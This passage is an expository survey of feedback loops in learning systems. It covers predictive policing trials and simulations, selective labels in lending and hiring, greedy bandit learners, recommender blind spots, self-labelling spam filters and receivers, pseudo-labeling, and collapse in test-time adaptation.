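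The number of areas that police can visit also matters. Semsar and colleagues discuss a simulation by Chapman and colleagues (2022), which applied PredPol's algorithm to randomly scattered crimes and sent police to the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 days, but not when the feedback was removed. Chapman and colleagues attributed the hot spots to the model, but Semsar and colleagues object that the limited number of patrols could also explain them. Sending all patrols to the ten top-ranked areas is a form of strong reinforcement, because a tiny lead in the ranking decides whether an area gets any extra patrols.

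Reports from residents can also be unrepresentative. Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of crime in Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, which used data on how often victims in each district go to the police. The algorithms predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate. This simulation had no feedback from patrols either, so the error came entirely from the data.

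Police departments may also start with records that reflect their own misconduct. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined places with documented unlawful policing and warned that predictions based on such records could perpetuate the harm. They could not properly assess the risk in Maricopa County, Arizona, because too little information about the prediction systems was public.

### Evidence from real patrols

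*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzed arrests from a randomized trial in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map with twenty target areas, each 500 by 500 feet. The map was randomly assigned to show areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which.

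The racial and ethnic composition of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or within the target areas (p = 0.40). Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but these areas also had more reported crime. The number of arrests per reported crime was about the same on both kinds of days in two divisions, and lower in the third on days when the algorithm chose the areas.

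The numbers within the target areas are small, however. In the Southwest division, police made 71 arrests of Black people in these areas on days when analysts chose the targets and 158 on days when the algorithm did. They made six arrests of white people under each method. With so few arrests of white people, the test could easily miss a moderate change in the racial makeup of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also cannot show whether arrests were already biased under both methods.

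The choice of data matters more for an avalanche effect. The Los Angeles algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims, while Lum and Isaac used drug crimes, which police mostly discover themselves. The trial and the Oakland simulation therefore do not contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

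The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the two methods alternated within the same divisions and any change that built up in the crime records would have affected both. Semsar and colleagues likewise object that the analysis did not examine where police become concentrated after long use. There is also a conflict of interest. Brantingham and Mohler co-wrote the trial's original 2015 report with other researchers, and several members of that group held a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

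Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, later studied PredPol in regular use in an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019, the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its daytime predictions, which changed the areas it selected. PredPol kept calculating the old selection but no longer sent it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare areas that officers were told to patrol with areas that the same formula had selected but officers were never told about.

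Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 target areas per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Traffic incidents, which officers often discover themselves, seemed to increase, though the evidence was weak. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the algorithm uses. Patrols that prevent burglaries lower an area's predicted risk because fewer burglaries enter the data, while patrols that uncover offenses that would otherwise go unrecorded raise it.

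One of PredPol's inputs, calls about gunshots, did change in a way that could contribute to a runaway loop. These calls rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 target areas, roughly as much as their average level, perhaps because residents were more willing to call with officers nearby or because officers heard the shots themselves. But serious crime fell by several times as much, so together the two changes probably lowered the predicted risk of patrolled areas. The algorithm also did not keep choosing the same places. Of the areas it selected at least once over about nine months, nearly half were selected for fewer than six day shifts, and only about 6 percent for more than 100.

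Although feedback in the crime data was weak, the patrols' effect on arrests differed by race. Jabri found that patrols reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime in and around the target areas, with no corresponding reduction for Black people. This differs from the Los Angeles result, but Jabri compared areas with and without algorithmic patrols, whereas the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing areas to patrol. She also had no data on where officers actually went, and she estimated the effect of a patrol, not what happened over many rounds of prediction.

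Testing a deployed system for a runaway loop would require data from each of those rounds. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) says researchers would need records of the system's recommendations, people's responses to them, and how the system retrained on the results. For policing, such data are scarce. The Markup (2021), an investigative technology news site, says there are few independent studies because companies have not released their raw data. Some of the best-known systems are also no longer used. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 after about a decade, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland's city council voted for a ban in January 2021.

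## When only the chosen cases show an outcome

Unlike police departments, which also receive crime reports from residents, lenders and employers have no second source of outcomes for the people they turn down. Their own decisions therefore determine which outcomes enter the data (premise 1). The harm this does depends on which errors go uncorrected and whether the system treats its data as a fair sample (premise 2).

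### Why only one kind of error lasts

A hypothetical lender serves 100 small groups of applicants, and in every group one borrower in ten defaults. The lender starts with data on ten loans to each group. By chance, about 35 groups will have no defaults, and the lender will estimate their risk at zero. About seven will have three or more defaults. The lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 20 percent, so it stops lending to these seven.

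Over the next year, the lender grants a few hundred loans to each of the other groups. The estimates for the 35 lucky groups rise to about 10 percent, which is correct. The seven unlucky groups get no loans, so their estimates stay at 32 percent on average. The lender began with five times as many groups rated at zero as refused, but only the errors about the refused groups remain. Its average estimate across all 100 groups is about 1.5 points too high, although it recorded every default and repayment correctly.

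Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They studied people and organizations, which often seem to dislike risk and change. They showed that repeating whatever has worked is enough to produce this behavior, because it creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky options, whose more variable results make a bad start more likely, and against novel options, which have no earlier results to offset a bad start.

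The bias weakens if the learner adapts slowly, responds imprecisely or remembers less reliably. But a learner like that is also more likely to persist with an option that really is bad.

### How many trials a good option needs

An employer hires from a school whose graduates succeed in the job 50 percent of the time. Graduates of a second school would succeed 60 percent of the time, but the employer does not know this. It hires a few of them and stops hiring from the second school if fewer than half succeed.

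With three trial hires, the system wrongly drops the better school if none or only one succeeds, which has a probability of 0.064 + 0.288, or about 35 percent. The probability falls to 17 percent with ten hires and about 6 percent with 50.

These figures assume that the employer decides only once. A system that keeps learning decides again after every update, so a run of bad luck has more chances to end the trial. The effect can be calculated with a count that rises by one for each success and falls by one for each failure. The school's record falls below 50 percent when the count falls below zero. If each hire succeeds with probability 0.6, the chance that the count ever falls *j* below its current level is (0.4/0.6)^*j*. An employer that checks the record after every hire, starting with the first, therefore has a two in three chance of dropping the better school at some point.

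| Hires before the first decision | Chance of dropping the better school, deciding once | Chance if the employer decides again after every later hire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 59% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% |
| 50 | 6% | 12% |

The opposite mistake, keeping a worse school, does much less harm because the employer continues to hire from the school and see the results. Suppose graduates of the new school succeed only 40 percent of the time. After three hires, there is again a 35 percent chance that the employer misjudges the school, this time by keeping it. If it checks after every hire, it drops the school after about 12 more hires on average, and by then it has hired roughly one fewer good employee than it could have. Wrongly dropping the better school means ten fewer good employees in every hundred hires, for as long as the employer keeps hiring.

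A small difference between the schools is easier to miss. If the new school's success rate is 52 percent, an employer that makes 50 trial hires and then checks after every further hire has about a three in four chance of eventually dropping the school. That mistake means only two fewer good employees per hundred hires.

### Sampling less instead of not at all

Few decision-makers avoid an option completely. A firm may prefer graduates of one university but hire some from another when too few of its favorites accept. Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the hot stove effect also occurs in such cases.

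In his main example, an option's payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice. If the average of the two results is positive, it tries ten more times, and if negative, only once more. It then averages all the results.

The first two results make up 2/12 of the final estimate after a good start and 2/3 of it after a bad one. Those two results typically average about 0.56 in a good start and −0.56 in a bad one. Later results are zero on average, so the final estimate is typically about 0.09 after a good start and −0.38 after a bad one. Both starts are equally likely, so the expected final estimate is −0.14. The final estimate is below zero for 58.7 percent of learners.

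More generally, if the learner takes *k* results first, then *h* more after a positive average or *l* more after a negative one, the bias is

−σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / (√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. With payoffs five times as variable, the bias is five times as large. It disappears if *h* equals *l*, and it becomes positive if the learner takes the larger sample after a bad start.

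Denrell proves that the final average is too low in expectation whenever a higher first average leads to a larger second sample, whatever the shape of the payoff distribution. The same is true of a learner that gives recent results more weight, provided its starting belief is unbiased. A lender's estimates of default risk tend instead to be too high, because it lends more where the estimate is low.

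This bias fades as the number of results grows. A lender that grants traders fewer loans will eventually correct its estimate, though this may take much longer than for other groups. A lender that refuses all traders never corrects its estimate, because it gets no results from them.

### Learners who know how their data arose

The argument does not depend on Premise 2. A learner can make these errors even when it takes into account how its sample came about, as a second version of the hiring example shows.

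This time, the employer knows that half of all new schools have a success rate of 60 percent and the other half 40 percent. It hires one graduate from each of 100 new schools. If a school's graduate fails, the chance that the school has the 60 percent rate falls to 40 percent, and the expected success rate of its graduates falls to 48 percent. This is below the familiar school's 50 percent, so the employer hires no one else from the new school. If the first graduate succeeds, the expected rate rises to 52 percent, and the employer hires many more and learns the school's real rate.

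On average, the employer ends up rating 50 schools at 48 percent, 30 at 60 percent and 20 at 40 percent. The mean of these ratings is 50 percent, which matches the true average. The 48 percent rating is also correct for the 50 dropped schools as a group, because 20 of them are good and 30 are bad. Yet 70 of the 100 schools are rated below the true average, and the employer has given up on 20 of the 50 good ones.

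This employer made no statistical mistake, but it lacks the results that would show which of the schools it dropped are good, and reanalyzing its existing data can't supply them. Denrell proves a similar result for bell-shaped distributions. Learners who update their beliefs correctly are right on average, but most of them underestimate an option if they take larger samples of it after a good start.

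*Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) reaches the same conclusion for a related model. Its decision-makers make systematic errors even though they process information perfectly and know how their sample arose. The errors arise when the search is "interested", meaning the searcher also cares about the results of the cases it samples. Lending and hiring are searches of this kind because each trial can cost money.

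An error can therefore persist even if premise 2 is false. If the lender knows that it has refused every trader, it has a reason to distrust its estimate of 30 percent, but this does not give it a better estimate.

### When a greedy learner stays with the worse option

Computer scientists study such choices as *multi-armed bandit* problems, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. Its *regret* is the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. If regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of decisions, the learner never stops choosing worse arms. A *greedy* learner always chooses the arm with the best current estimate and never tries another just to learn about it. The lender in the earlier examples is greedy in this sense.

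In a classic example of failure, a greedy learner starts by trying each arm once. If the better arm succeeds 60 percent of the time and the worse one 50 percent, there is a 20 percent chance that the better arm fails its trial while the worse one succeeds. The better arm's estimate is then zero, and the worse arm's estimate can never fall that low because its record includes a success. The learner therefore never chooses the better arm again.

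More starting data reduce this risk, but only slowly when the two arms are similar. The chance that the better arm fails all of its first ten trials is only about 1 in 10,000, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that a greedy learner can get stuck much more often than that. They considered two arms that each either succeed or fail, with *N* starting trials of each. If the difference Δ between the arms is small compared with 1/√*N*, the chance that the learner never chooses the better arm is at least a constant times 1/√*N*, so four times as much starting data only halves this minimum risk. When Δ is larger, the minimum falls exponentially with *N*Δ², so the starting data protect an arm well if it is clearly better. The proof doesn't specify the constant, so the result shows how the risk changes with the data but gives no percentage for a particular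 lender.

Banihashem and colleagues also considered choosers who judge each arm by the low end of its confidence interval, as a lender might do when it adds a safety margin for groups with few past loans. This caution does not help, because the minimum risk has the same form whatever the size of the margin. If even a small share of choosers is optimistic and uses the high end instead, the loss falls greatly, which is one argument for deliberate exploration.

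These results concern arms that provide no information about each other. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) examines cases where they do. For example, if a learner knows the sum of two arms' success rates, every trial of one arm also measures the other, and greedy learning works.

For problems with a finite number of possibilities, they found the exact dividing line. It depends on what they call a *decoy*, a false description of the world that makes an inferior arm look like the best one but gives the correct average payoff for that arm. A learner that believes the decoy keeps choosing the inferior arm and gets the payoffs the decoy predicts, so it sees no evidence that the decoy is false.

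Similarly, the lender believes that 30 percent of traders default, and it is right about everyone else. It lends only to non-traders, and those loans turn out as it predicted.

If no decoy exists, the regret of a greedy learner grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. If one exists, a learner that starts with a single trial of each arm has a positive chance of choosing the decoy's arm forever. The proof combines two events: the first trials of all the other arms happen to match the decoy's predictions, and the average payoff of the decoy's arm stays close to its true value from then on. These events are independent because they involve different arms, and each has a positive probability, so the probability that both happen is also positive.

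Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that that probability may be very small. "Failure" in their theorem means only that getting stuck is possible. They also show that where greedy learning succeeds, the problem is so easy that any reasonable method would succeed too. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), a positive chance of failure is typical for bandits with a fixed set of arms.

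### Free exploration from varied cases

Variety among real applicants can take the place of deliberate exploration. Suppose the lender's model adds up the effects of several characteristics, and errors in its first data lead it to add 12 percentage points to the estimated risk of every market trader. An otherwise average trader is then rated at 22 percent and gets no loan. But a trader with large savings, who would otherwise be rated at 5 percent, is rated at 17 percent and does get one. When such traders repay as reliably as other people with large savings, the model reduces the 12 points toward zero, and traders with average savings can soon get loans too.

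This is the best reason to doubt that early errors usually last. Kannan and colleagues (2018) and Bastani and colleagues (2021), whose results Slivkins and colleagues summarize, proved that greedy learning can come close to the best possible performance under conditions of this kind. In one version, the features of each option vary randomly by an amount σ, and the regret after *T* decisions is at most about √*T*/σ, ignoring slowly growing factors. The average regret per decision therefore shrinks toward zero as *T* grows, but halving σ doubles the bound.

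Slivkins and colleagues explain why this works. If the features of every option vary independently and in every direction, then any way of choosing eventually reveals the effect of every feature. This rules out every decoy, even if the variation is very small.

Banihashem and colleagues call the assumptions behind these results very strong, and lending can violate them in several ways. In the theorem, every choice produces an outcome that depends on the features, but refusing a loan produces no outcome. Variety therefore helps a lender only if it lifts some of the underrated applicants over the threshold. In the original example, the lender overestimated the traders' risk by 20 points, so a trader who would otherwise be rated at 5 percent would have been rated at 25 percent and refused like the rest.

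Variety also does not help if the chosen cases do not differ in the feature that the system misjudges. Slivkins and colleagues construct a case in which the best option has a feature that no other option shares. A greedy learner that underrates this feature chooses the other options and learns nothing about it, however much those options vary. Similarly, a lender that refuses all market traders cannot learn how being a trader affects repayment, because none of its borrowers are traders.

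Finally, the lender must be able to learn about the people it refuses from those it accepts. A model that adds up effects allows this, since the 12 points apply to rich and poor traders alike. Slivkins and colleagues also examined a weaker assumption, that similar cases have similar outcomes. The lender then learns little about poor traders from loans to rich ones, and greedy learning can fail in almost all problems, even with varied cases. Adding up effects is riskier, however, because one effect may depend on another. If large savings protect traders more than other borrowers, for example, the lender will judge poor traders too favorably based on rich traders' good record.

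Experiments have not established how often free exploration is enough in practice. Slivkins and colleagues describe the results of large-scale tests as mixed. Some show a need for exploration, while in others, such as those of Bietti and colleagues (2021), greedy learning performs well. They also cite work showing that greedy learners lose little when very many options are almost equally good. A lender with many other reliable applicants may therefore lose hardly anything by refusing traders. But regret counts only the lender's losses. Traders who are refused loans may lose a great deal, and a lender that measures its success by profit will not notice.

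### Testing on the same missing cases

The lender also needs outcomes to test its model. It can set aside some past loans before training and compare the model's predictions with what happened. But these loans all went to people it accepted, so they don't show whether it was right to refuse the others. This is the *selective labels* problem. The lender in the example with 100 groups could predict almost perfectly which of its borrowers will default and still be wrong about all seven groups it refuses.

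The problem is harder if people made the earlier decisions using information they did not record. Suppose half of all traders have a permanent stall and default 4 percent of the time, while the rest default 16 percent of the time. Loan officers lend only to traders with a stall, but the files do not mention stalls. A model trained on these files will estimate every trader's risk at 4 percent, although the average for all traders is 10 percent. Testing the model on other past loans will not reveal the error, because those loans also went only to traders with a stall.

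This error makes the model too lenient, so the lender will correct it once the model starts granting loans to both kinds of trader. The lender will learn of the error from about six unexpected defaults per 100 loans.

Some statistical corrections give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble those the lender usually refuses. Like the correction for police patrols, they need at least a few such cases. They also need the files to contain the information that the earlier decisions depended on, and these files would not, because the stalls are missing from them.

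### Experiments with recommendations

A recommender system usually learns whether someone likes an item, such as a movie or product, only after suggesting it to them. Customers can produce the hot stove effect even without an algorithm. If people avoid products with poor reviews and only buyers write reviews, a product that starts with poor reviews gets few new ones to correct them. Denrell cites a study of this effect by Le Mens and colleagues (2018).

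In *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020) simulated a recommender that learns what one user likes. In each of 200 rounds, the system selected an item, the simulated user labeled it as liked or disliked, and the system updated its model. They compared three ways of selecting items. A *filter* favored items the user would probably like, *active learning* chose items the model was least certain about, and the third method chose at random. They repeated each simulation 40 times.

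The labels were always correct, but the model could still be wrong about items the user never saw. Sun and colleagues measured this with the *blind spot*, the set of items that the user likes but the model rates as less than 50 percent likely to be liked.

The first experiment used artificial data, in which liked and disliked items formed two slightly overlapping clouds of points. With the filter, the model predicted that the user would like fewer and fewer items. Random selection and active learning came close to the correct boundary between the clouds. The effect of the filter was statistically clear but small. The blind spot grew from about 7 of the 200 liked items in the test to about 8, or 4 percent. Even a perfect boundary would have missed about 5, because the clouds overlap.

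The effect was much larger with real ratings from MovieLens, a movie recommendation site. Sun and colleagues chose a user who had rated more than 2,300 movies and counted ratings above 3 out of 5 as liked. The model could use only the movies' genres, and it started with 300 liked movies and 200 disliked ones. After 200 rounds with the filter, the blind spot contained 75 percent of the liked movies in the test. Genres probably predict taste poorly, which would leave far more room for error than in the artificial data. The 75 percent also includes movies that the model already underrated at the start, so feedback did not cause all of it.

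Sun and colleagues repeated the simulation for seven other active users. The filter enlarged the blind spot for all eight, by between 0.7 and 1.9 standard deviations, while random selection enlarged it for some and reduced it for others. However, all eight had rated over a thousand movies each, so they are not typical users.

The errors grew in these simulations, whereas the estimate for the market traders only stayed the same. The difference probably comes from how the model learned. Sun and colleagues used a *naive Bayes* classifier, which learns from examples what features liked and disliked items tend to have. The filter mostly supplied items that the classifier already rated as very likable, and the classifier treated them as a fair sample, as premise 2 states, so its description of a liked item became narrower. A method that estimates only how likely the user is to like an item with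 given features might have been less affected.

More feedback made the blind spot larger. In the artificial data, the filter enlarged it by 1.2 standard deviations when the user labeled every item and by 0.8 when the user labeled half of them. When the user labeled only one item in a hundred, or about two in the whole simulation, the blind spot did not change noticeably. A company that tried to fix the errors by collecting more ratings through the same filter could therefore make the errors larger.

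Users can also select the data themselves. In another version, the user was ten times as likely to label an item if they liked it than if they disliked it. Under random selection, the model then overestimated how many items the user would like, predicting more than before. The filter's results hardly changed, because it already showed mostly items that the model predicted the user would like.

### Starting with an unbalanced sample

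Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of unrepresentative starting data (premise 4). In the artificial data, liked and disliked items were equally common. Some simulations started with 100 items of each kind, and others with 100 of one kind and 10 of the other. Before any feedback, accuracy was 98.2 percent with the balanced start, and 94 and 95 percent with the two unbalanced starts. The correct boundary has an accuracy of 98.5 percent.

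Sun and colleagues then counted how many test items the model classified differently after 200 rounds. The number was higher after an unbalanced start, whichever way the system selected items. They conclude that the initial imbalance significantly affects the final model.

This count does not show whether the early error lasted. A model that starts further from the correct boundary has more to correct, so it should change more items if learning works well. The increase under random selection may be this correction. With the filter, the changes could be corrections, new errors or both. Comparing the final accuracy of the three starts would have separated these possibilities.

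Unbalanced starts are common in practice. Sun and colleagues report that in one MovieLens data set, around 65 percent of users had rated more movies above their own average than below it. New users often begin by rating things they already know and like, and some services ask them to rate popular items first. But Sun and colleagues varied the starting balance only in the artificial data, where the two kinds of items were easy to tell apart and a wrong start was easier to correct than with real movie ratings.

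## When the system's decisions supply or alter the labels

When a lender has no outcome for someone it refused, it can leave the outcome blank or record its own decision there, as the lender did when it recorded forty refused traders as bad risks. Recording the decision makes premise 1 true of the labels by design, and premise 2 is also true if the training method treats these labels like real ones. Yet since the 1960s engineers have built systems that learn from their own decisions, because such labels cost nothing, and many of these systems became more accurate.

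### Receivers that learn from their own decisions

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern in noise. If a teacher tells the machine each time whether the pattern was there, it eventually becomes the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output and found that this version never quite becomes the best detector but performs almost as well in any practical case.

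Engineers call it *decision-directed* learning when a system uses its own decisions as labels. *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors* (Davisson and Schwartz, 1970) describes a receiver that does not know how common each signal is. It needs these frequencies because it should require stronger evidence before reporting a rare signal, so it estimates them from its own past decisions. A series of wrong decisions distorts the estimates, which causes more wrong decisions. The paper calls this a *runaway*. With two signals, it ends with the receiver reporting the same one every time.

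It can be proved that a runaway is always possible, and that it is certain if the signal is too weak compared with the noise. But a moderately strong signal is enough to make it quite improbable.

### A threshold that resets itself

A simple spam filter shows how the same method can correct one error and create another. The filter scores each message. The scores follow a bell curve centered at −1 for ordinary messages and +1 for spam, both with a standard deviation of 1. The filter marks every message above a threshold as spam and stores that decision as the label. After each round, it moves the threshold to the midpoint between the average scores of the two groups it has just labeled.

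In the first mailbox, half of the messages are spam, so the correct threshold is 0. Suppose the filter starts at 0.5. The scores of the messages it marks average 1.46 and those of the others average −0.89, so the new threshold is 0.28. The next two are 0.16 and 0.09. The amplification factor is about 0.57, and the error shrinks toward zero even though nobody corrects any labels. It shrinks because a threshold that is 0.5 too high raises each average by only about 0.28.

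In the second mailbox, only 10 percent of the messages are spam. The filter starts at a threshold of 1.1, which now causes the fewest errors.

| Round | Threshold | Messages marked as spam | Messages labeled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.10 | 6% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 22% | 16% |
| 3 | −0.23 | 29% | 21% |
| Long run | −0.66 | 43% | 34% |

In the long run, almost four in five messages in the spam folder are ordinary. A filter that marked nothing as spam would be wrong about only 10 percent of messages.

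Self-labelling causes only part of this increase. Even with correct labels, the midpoint rule would put the threshold at 0 and mark 23 percent of the messages, because it does not adjust for how rare spam is. The filter's own labels cause the rise from 23 to 43 percent. Ordinary messages that the filter marks as spam lower the spam group's average score, which lowers the threshold, so the filter marks more ordinary messages.

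A filter that accounts for the rarity of spam can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the filter is given both bell curves and always uses the best threshold for its current estimate of the spam share. Like the receiver that Davisson and Schwartz analyzed, it bases this estimate on its own decisions, in this case those from the previous round. It starts with the correct estimate of 10 percent but marks only 6 percent of the messages, because the best threshold lets more than half of the spam through. With 6 percent as its new estimate, it requires stronger evidence and marks 4.4 percent, then 3.5 percent in the next round. On average, the estimate settles at about 1.2 percent, and the filter catches only one spam message in eight or nine. If chance variation in a batch lowers the estimate below about 0.4 percent, it keeps falling until the filter marks nothing.

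This error can be removed if the filter's error rates are known. At a threshold of 1.1, the filter catches 46.1 percent of spam and wrongly marks 1.8 percent of ordinary messages. If it marks 6.2 percent of all messages, the spam share must be 10 percent, since 0.1 × 46.1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 6.2. Kazakos and Davisson (1980), in *An improved decision-directed detector*, developed algorithms that correct the estimated frequencies so that their bias disappears in the long run. A system that does this no longer satisfies premise 2, because it doesn't treat its own decisions as correct labels. But the algorithms require the exact distribution of the data for each kind of signal, and for a lender, the distributions for good and bad borrowers are most of what it needs to learn.

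### When self-labelling improves a model

The spam filter does much better when the two kinds of message are easier to tell apart. If the bell curves are centered at −2 and +2, the amplification factor in the first mailbox falls from 0.57 to 0.22. In the second mailbox, the share marked as spam settles at about 14 percent instead of 43, close to the true 10 percent.

Ignoring uncertain cases also helps. Suppose the filter, with the original bell curves, calculates its averages only from messages that score at least one point above or below the threshold. The share in the second mailbox then settles at about 29 percent instead of 43 percent. This is still almost three times the true share, because some ordinary messages score far enough above the threshold to be included with the wrong label. Using all the messages but giving a random half of them correct labels has about the same effect.

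A good start matters most when the first decisions would otherwise be mostly wrong. *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence* (1980) describes how engineers dealt with this when sending data over telephone lines. Each line distorts the signal in its own way, and the receiver has to learn how to undo the distortion. The sender usually begins with a short sequence of data that the receiver already knows. This data provides independent labels, which can make the receiver accurate enough to continue learning from its own decisions.

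Baird and Nagy (1994), in *Self-correcting 100-font classifier*, started with a program that could already read 100 typefaces reasonably well. It then read some text and retrained on its own readings, which let it adapt to the typeface of that text. In tests on 6.4 million artificially distorted images of characters, this improved accuracy for 95 of the 100 typefaces and reduced the error rate by a factor of 2.5 on average. Printed characters are a favorable case because most of the first readings are right and reading a typeface does not change it.

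But a good start protects a system only if the learning rule tends to keep an accurate model accurate. In the second mailbox, the filter started at the best possible threshold, and its own updates moved it away.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Developers of neural networks often have a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In *pseudo-labeling*, the network predicts labels for the unlabeled examples and then trains on its predictions. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of wrong predictions in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. The network learns its mistakes, its confidence in them rises, and they become harder to correct. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*, after the human tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

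Arazo and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common categories. With 4,000 labeled images, simple pseudo-labeling had an error rate of 11.4 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for a network that learned from the labeled images alone. With 500 labeled images, the rates were 52.4 and 43.6 percent. The settings for these tests differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pseudo-labeling reduced errors with 4,000 labels and increased them with 500.

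Arazo and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, *mixup*, blends pairs of images and their labels, which makes the network less confident in any single label. The second was to repeat the labeled images so that every training batch of 100 images contained at least 16 of them. With 500 labels, a batch would otherwise contain only about one labeled image on average.

| Method, with 500 labeled images | Error rate |
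|---|---|
| Simple pseudo-labelling | 52.4% |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% |
| Mixup | 32.1% |
| Both | 13.7% |

In the amplification formula, the second remedy lowers the share of self-labeled data in each batch from 99 percent to 84 percent. It required no new labels, only more weight on the existing ones. With mixup and at least 64 labeled images per batch, the benefit was smaller and the error rate was 19.4 percent, probably because the network saw the same 500 images too often. The result also depended on the network. Even with both remedies, another common design had an error rate of 29.5 percent until Arazo and colleagues added further measures against learning the examples too closely.

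*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) confirms that confirmation bias is worse when labels are scarce. It also finds that extra pseudo-labels from another source help most early in training, when the network itself makes the most mistakes. This supports premise 4.

These results are hard to apply to lending or medicine because the method assumes that every category is equally common. Early in training, a network can reduce its measured error by assigning every image to the same category. To prevent this, Arazo and colleagues penalized the network when its average predictions differed from an equal share for every category. Equal shares are correct for CIFAR-10, but in a mailbox with 10 percent spam, the penalty would push the filter toward marking half of the messages as spam. An operator could use the real shares instead, but would need independent labels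 to measure them.

### Adapting to new conditions without labels

An image classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes on images with fog or snow. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts such a model to the images it receives in use, without any correct labels. Tent, a well-known method, updates the model after each batch to make its predictions more confident. This is a mild form of self-labelling, because each update slightly raises the probability of the labels the model already scored as likely.

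Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that earlier tests of these methods were too short. They built a test with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as before, in which the distortion gradually changes from one kind to another. They call a model *collapsed* if it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation. All but one of the leading methods collapsed, including several with safeguards against this. On the easiest version of the test, the model without adaptation classified 34 percent of the images correctly, while Tent averaged 4 percent.

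Press and colleagues then tried a simple remedy, RDumb, which uses an existing technique called ETA but restores the model's original weights every 1,000 steps.

| Method | Accuracy on the medium version | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.3% | 20.5% |
| Tent | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| ETA | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| EATA, which keeps the weights close to their original values | 35.4% | 35.5% |
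| RDumb, which is ETA with resets | 38.9% | 37.9% |

The resets work because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. It reaches its best accuracy after about 200 steps, so the model is at a disadvantage only briefly after each reset. A reset deletes the errors before they can build up, but it does not correct any labels. Press and colleagues also tested a method that only recalculates the average and spread of the network's internal signals for each batch. It never collapsed, and its average accuracy was 28.9 percent. It has no feedback loop because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

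Resets don't fully solve the problem. With one of nine network designs, RDumb scored 8.0 percent on the hardest images, below the unadapted model's 9.3 percent. The best interval also depends on the method. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a different adaptation method and compares several reset intervals for it. Average accuracy was 7.7 percent with an interval of 1,000 and 35.9 percent with an interval of 20,000. Resetting when the model showed signs of being close to collapse raised average accuracy to 38.3 percent. An operator without correct labels can't easily measure which interval is best.

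Another common safeguard uses two copies of the model. The *student* learns from the predictions of the *teacher*, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. In a typical setting, each teacher weight is updated to 99.9 percent of its old value plus 0.1 percent of the student's. The teacher's starting weights then make up 37 percent of the average after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000. The averaging therefore delays the student's errors but doesn't stop them from reaching the teacher.

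In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing models the same series of distorted images 20 times. With one simple training objective, the student's average accuracy was 27.3 percent in the normal test but 7.9 percent in this longer one. When the researchers never updated the teacher, the figures were 28.8 and 31.3 percent. A frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they do not get worse, since the student cannot influence it.

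They also added a frozen teacher to four published methods and ran each on five long tests with two batch sizes. Accuracy fell at least 1 percent below the original model's in 21 of the 40 results with the moving teacher, but in only three with the frozen one. However, a frozen teacher limits what the student can learn. CoTTA, one of the methods, averaged 52.8 percent accuracy over the 20 repetitions with the moving teacher and 35.4 percent with the frozen one. The ranking can reverse over a longer period. With a teacher that moved even more slowly, CoTTA was ahead of the frozen version after 20 repetitions but well behind it after 100.

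RDumb was still competitive in this comparison three years after its publication. With batches of 64 images, it had the highest average accuracy, at 53.3 percent. With batches of ten, it reached 46.2 percent, behind the best method with a frozen teacher at 48.8 percent.

### Models that reward their own majority answer

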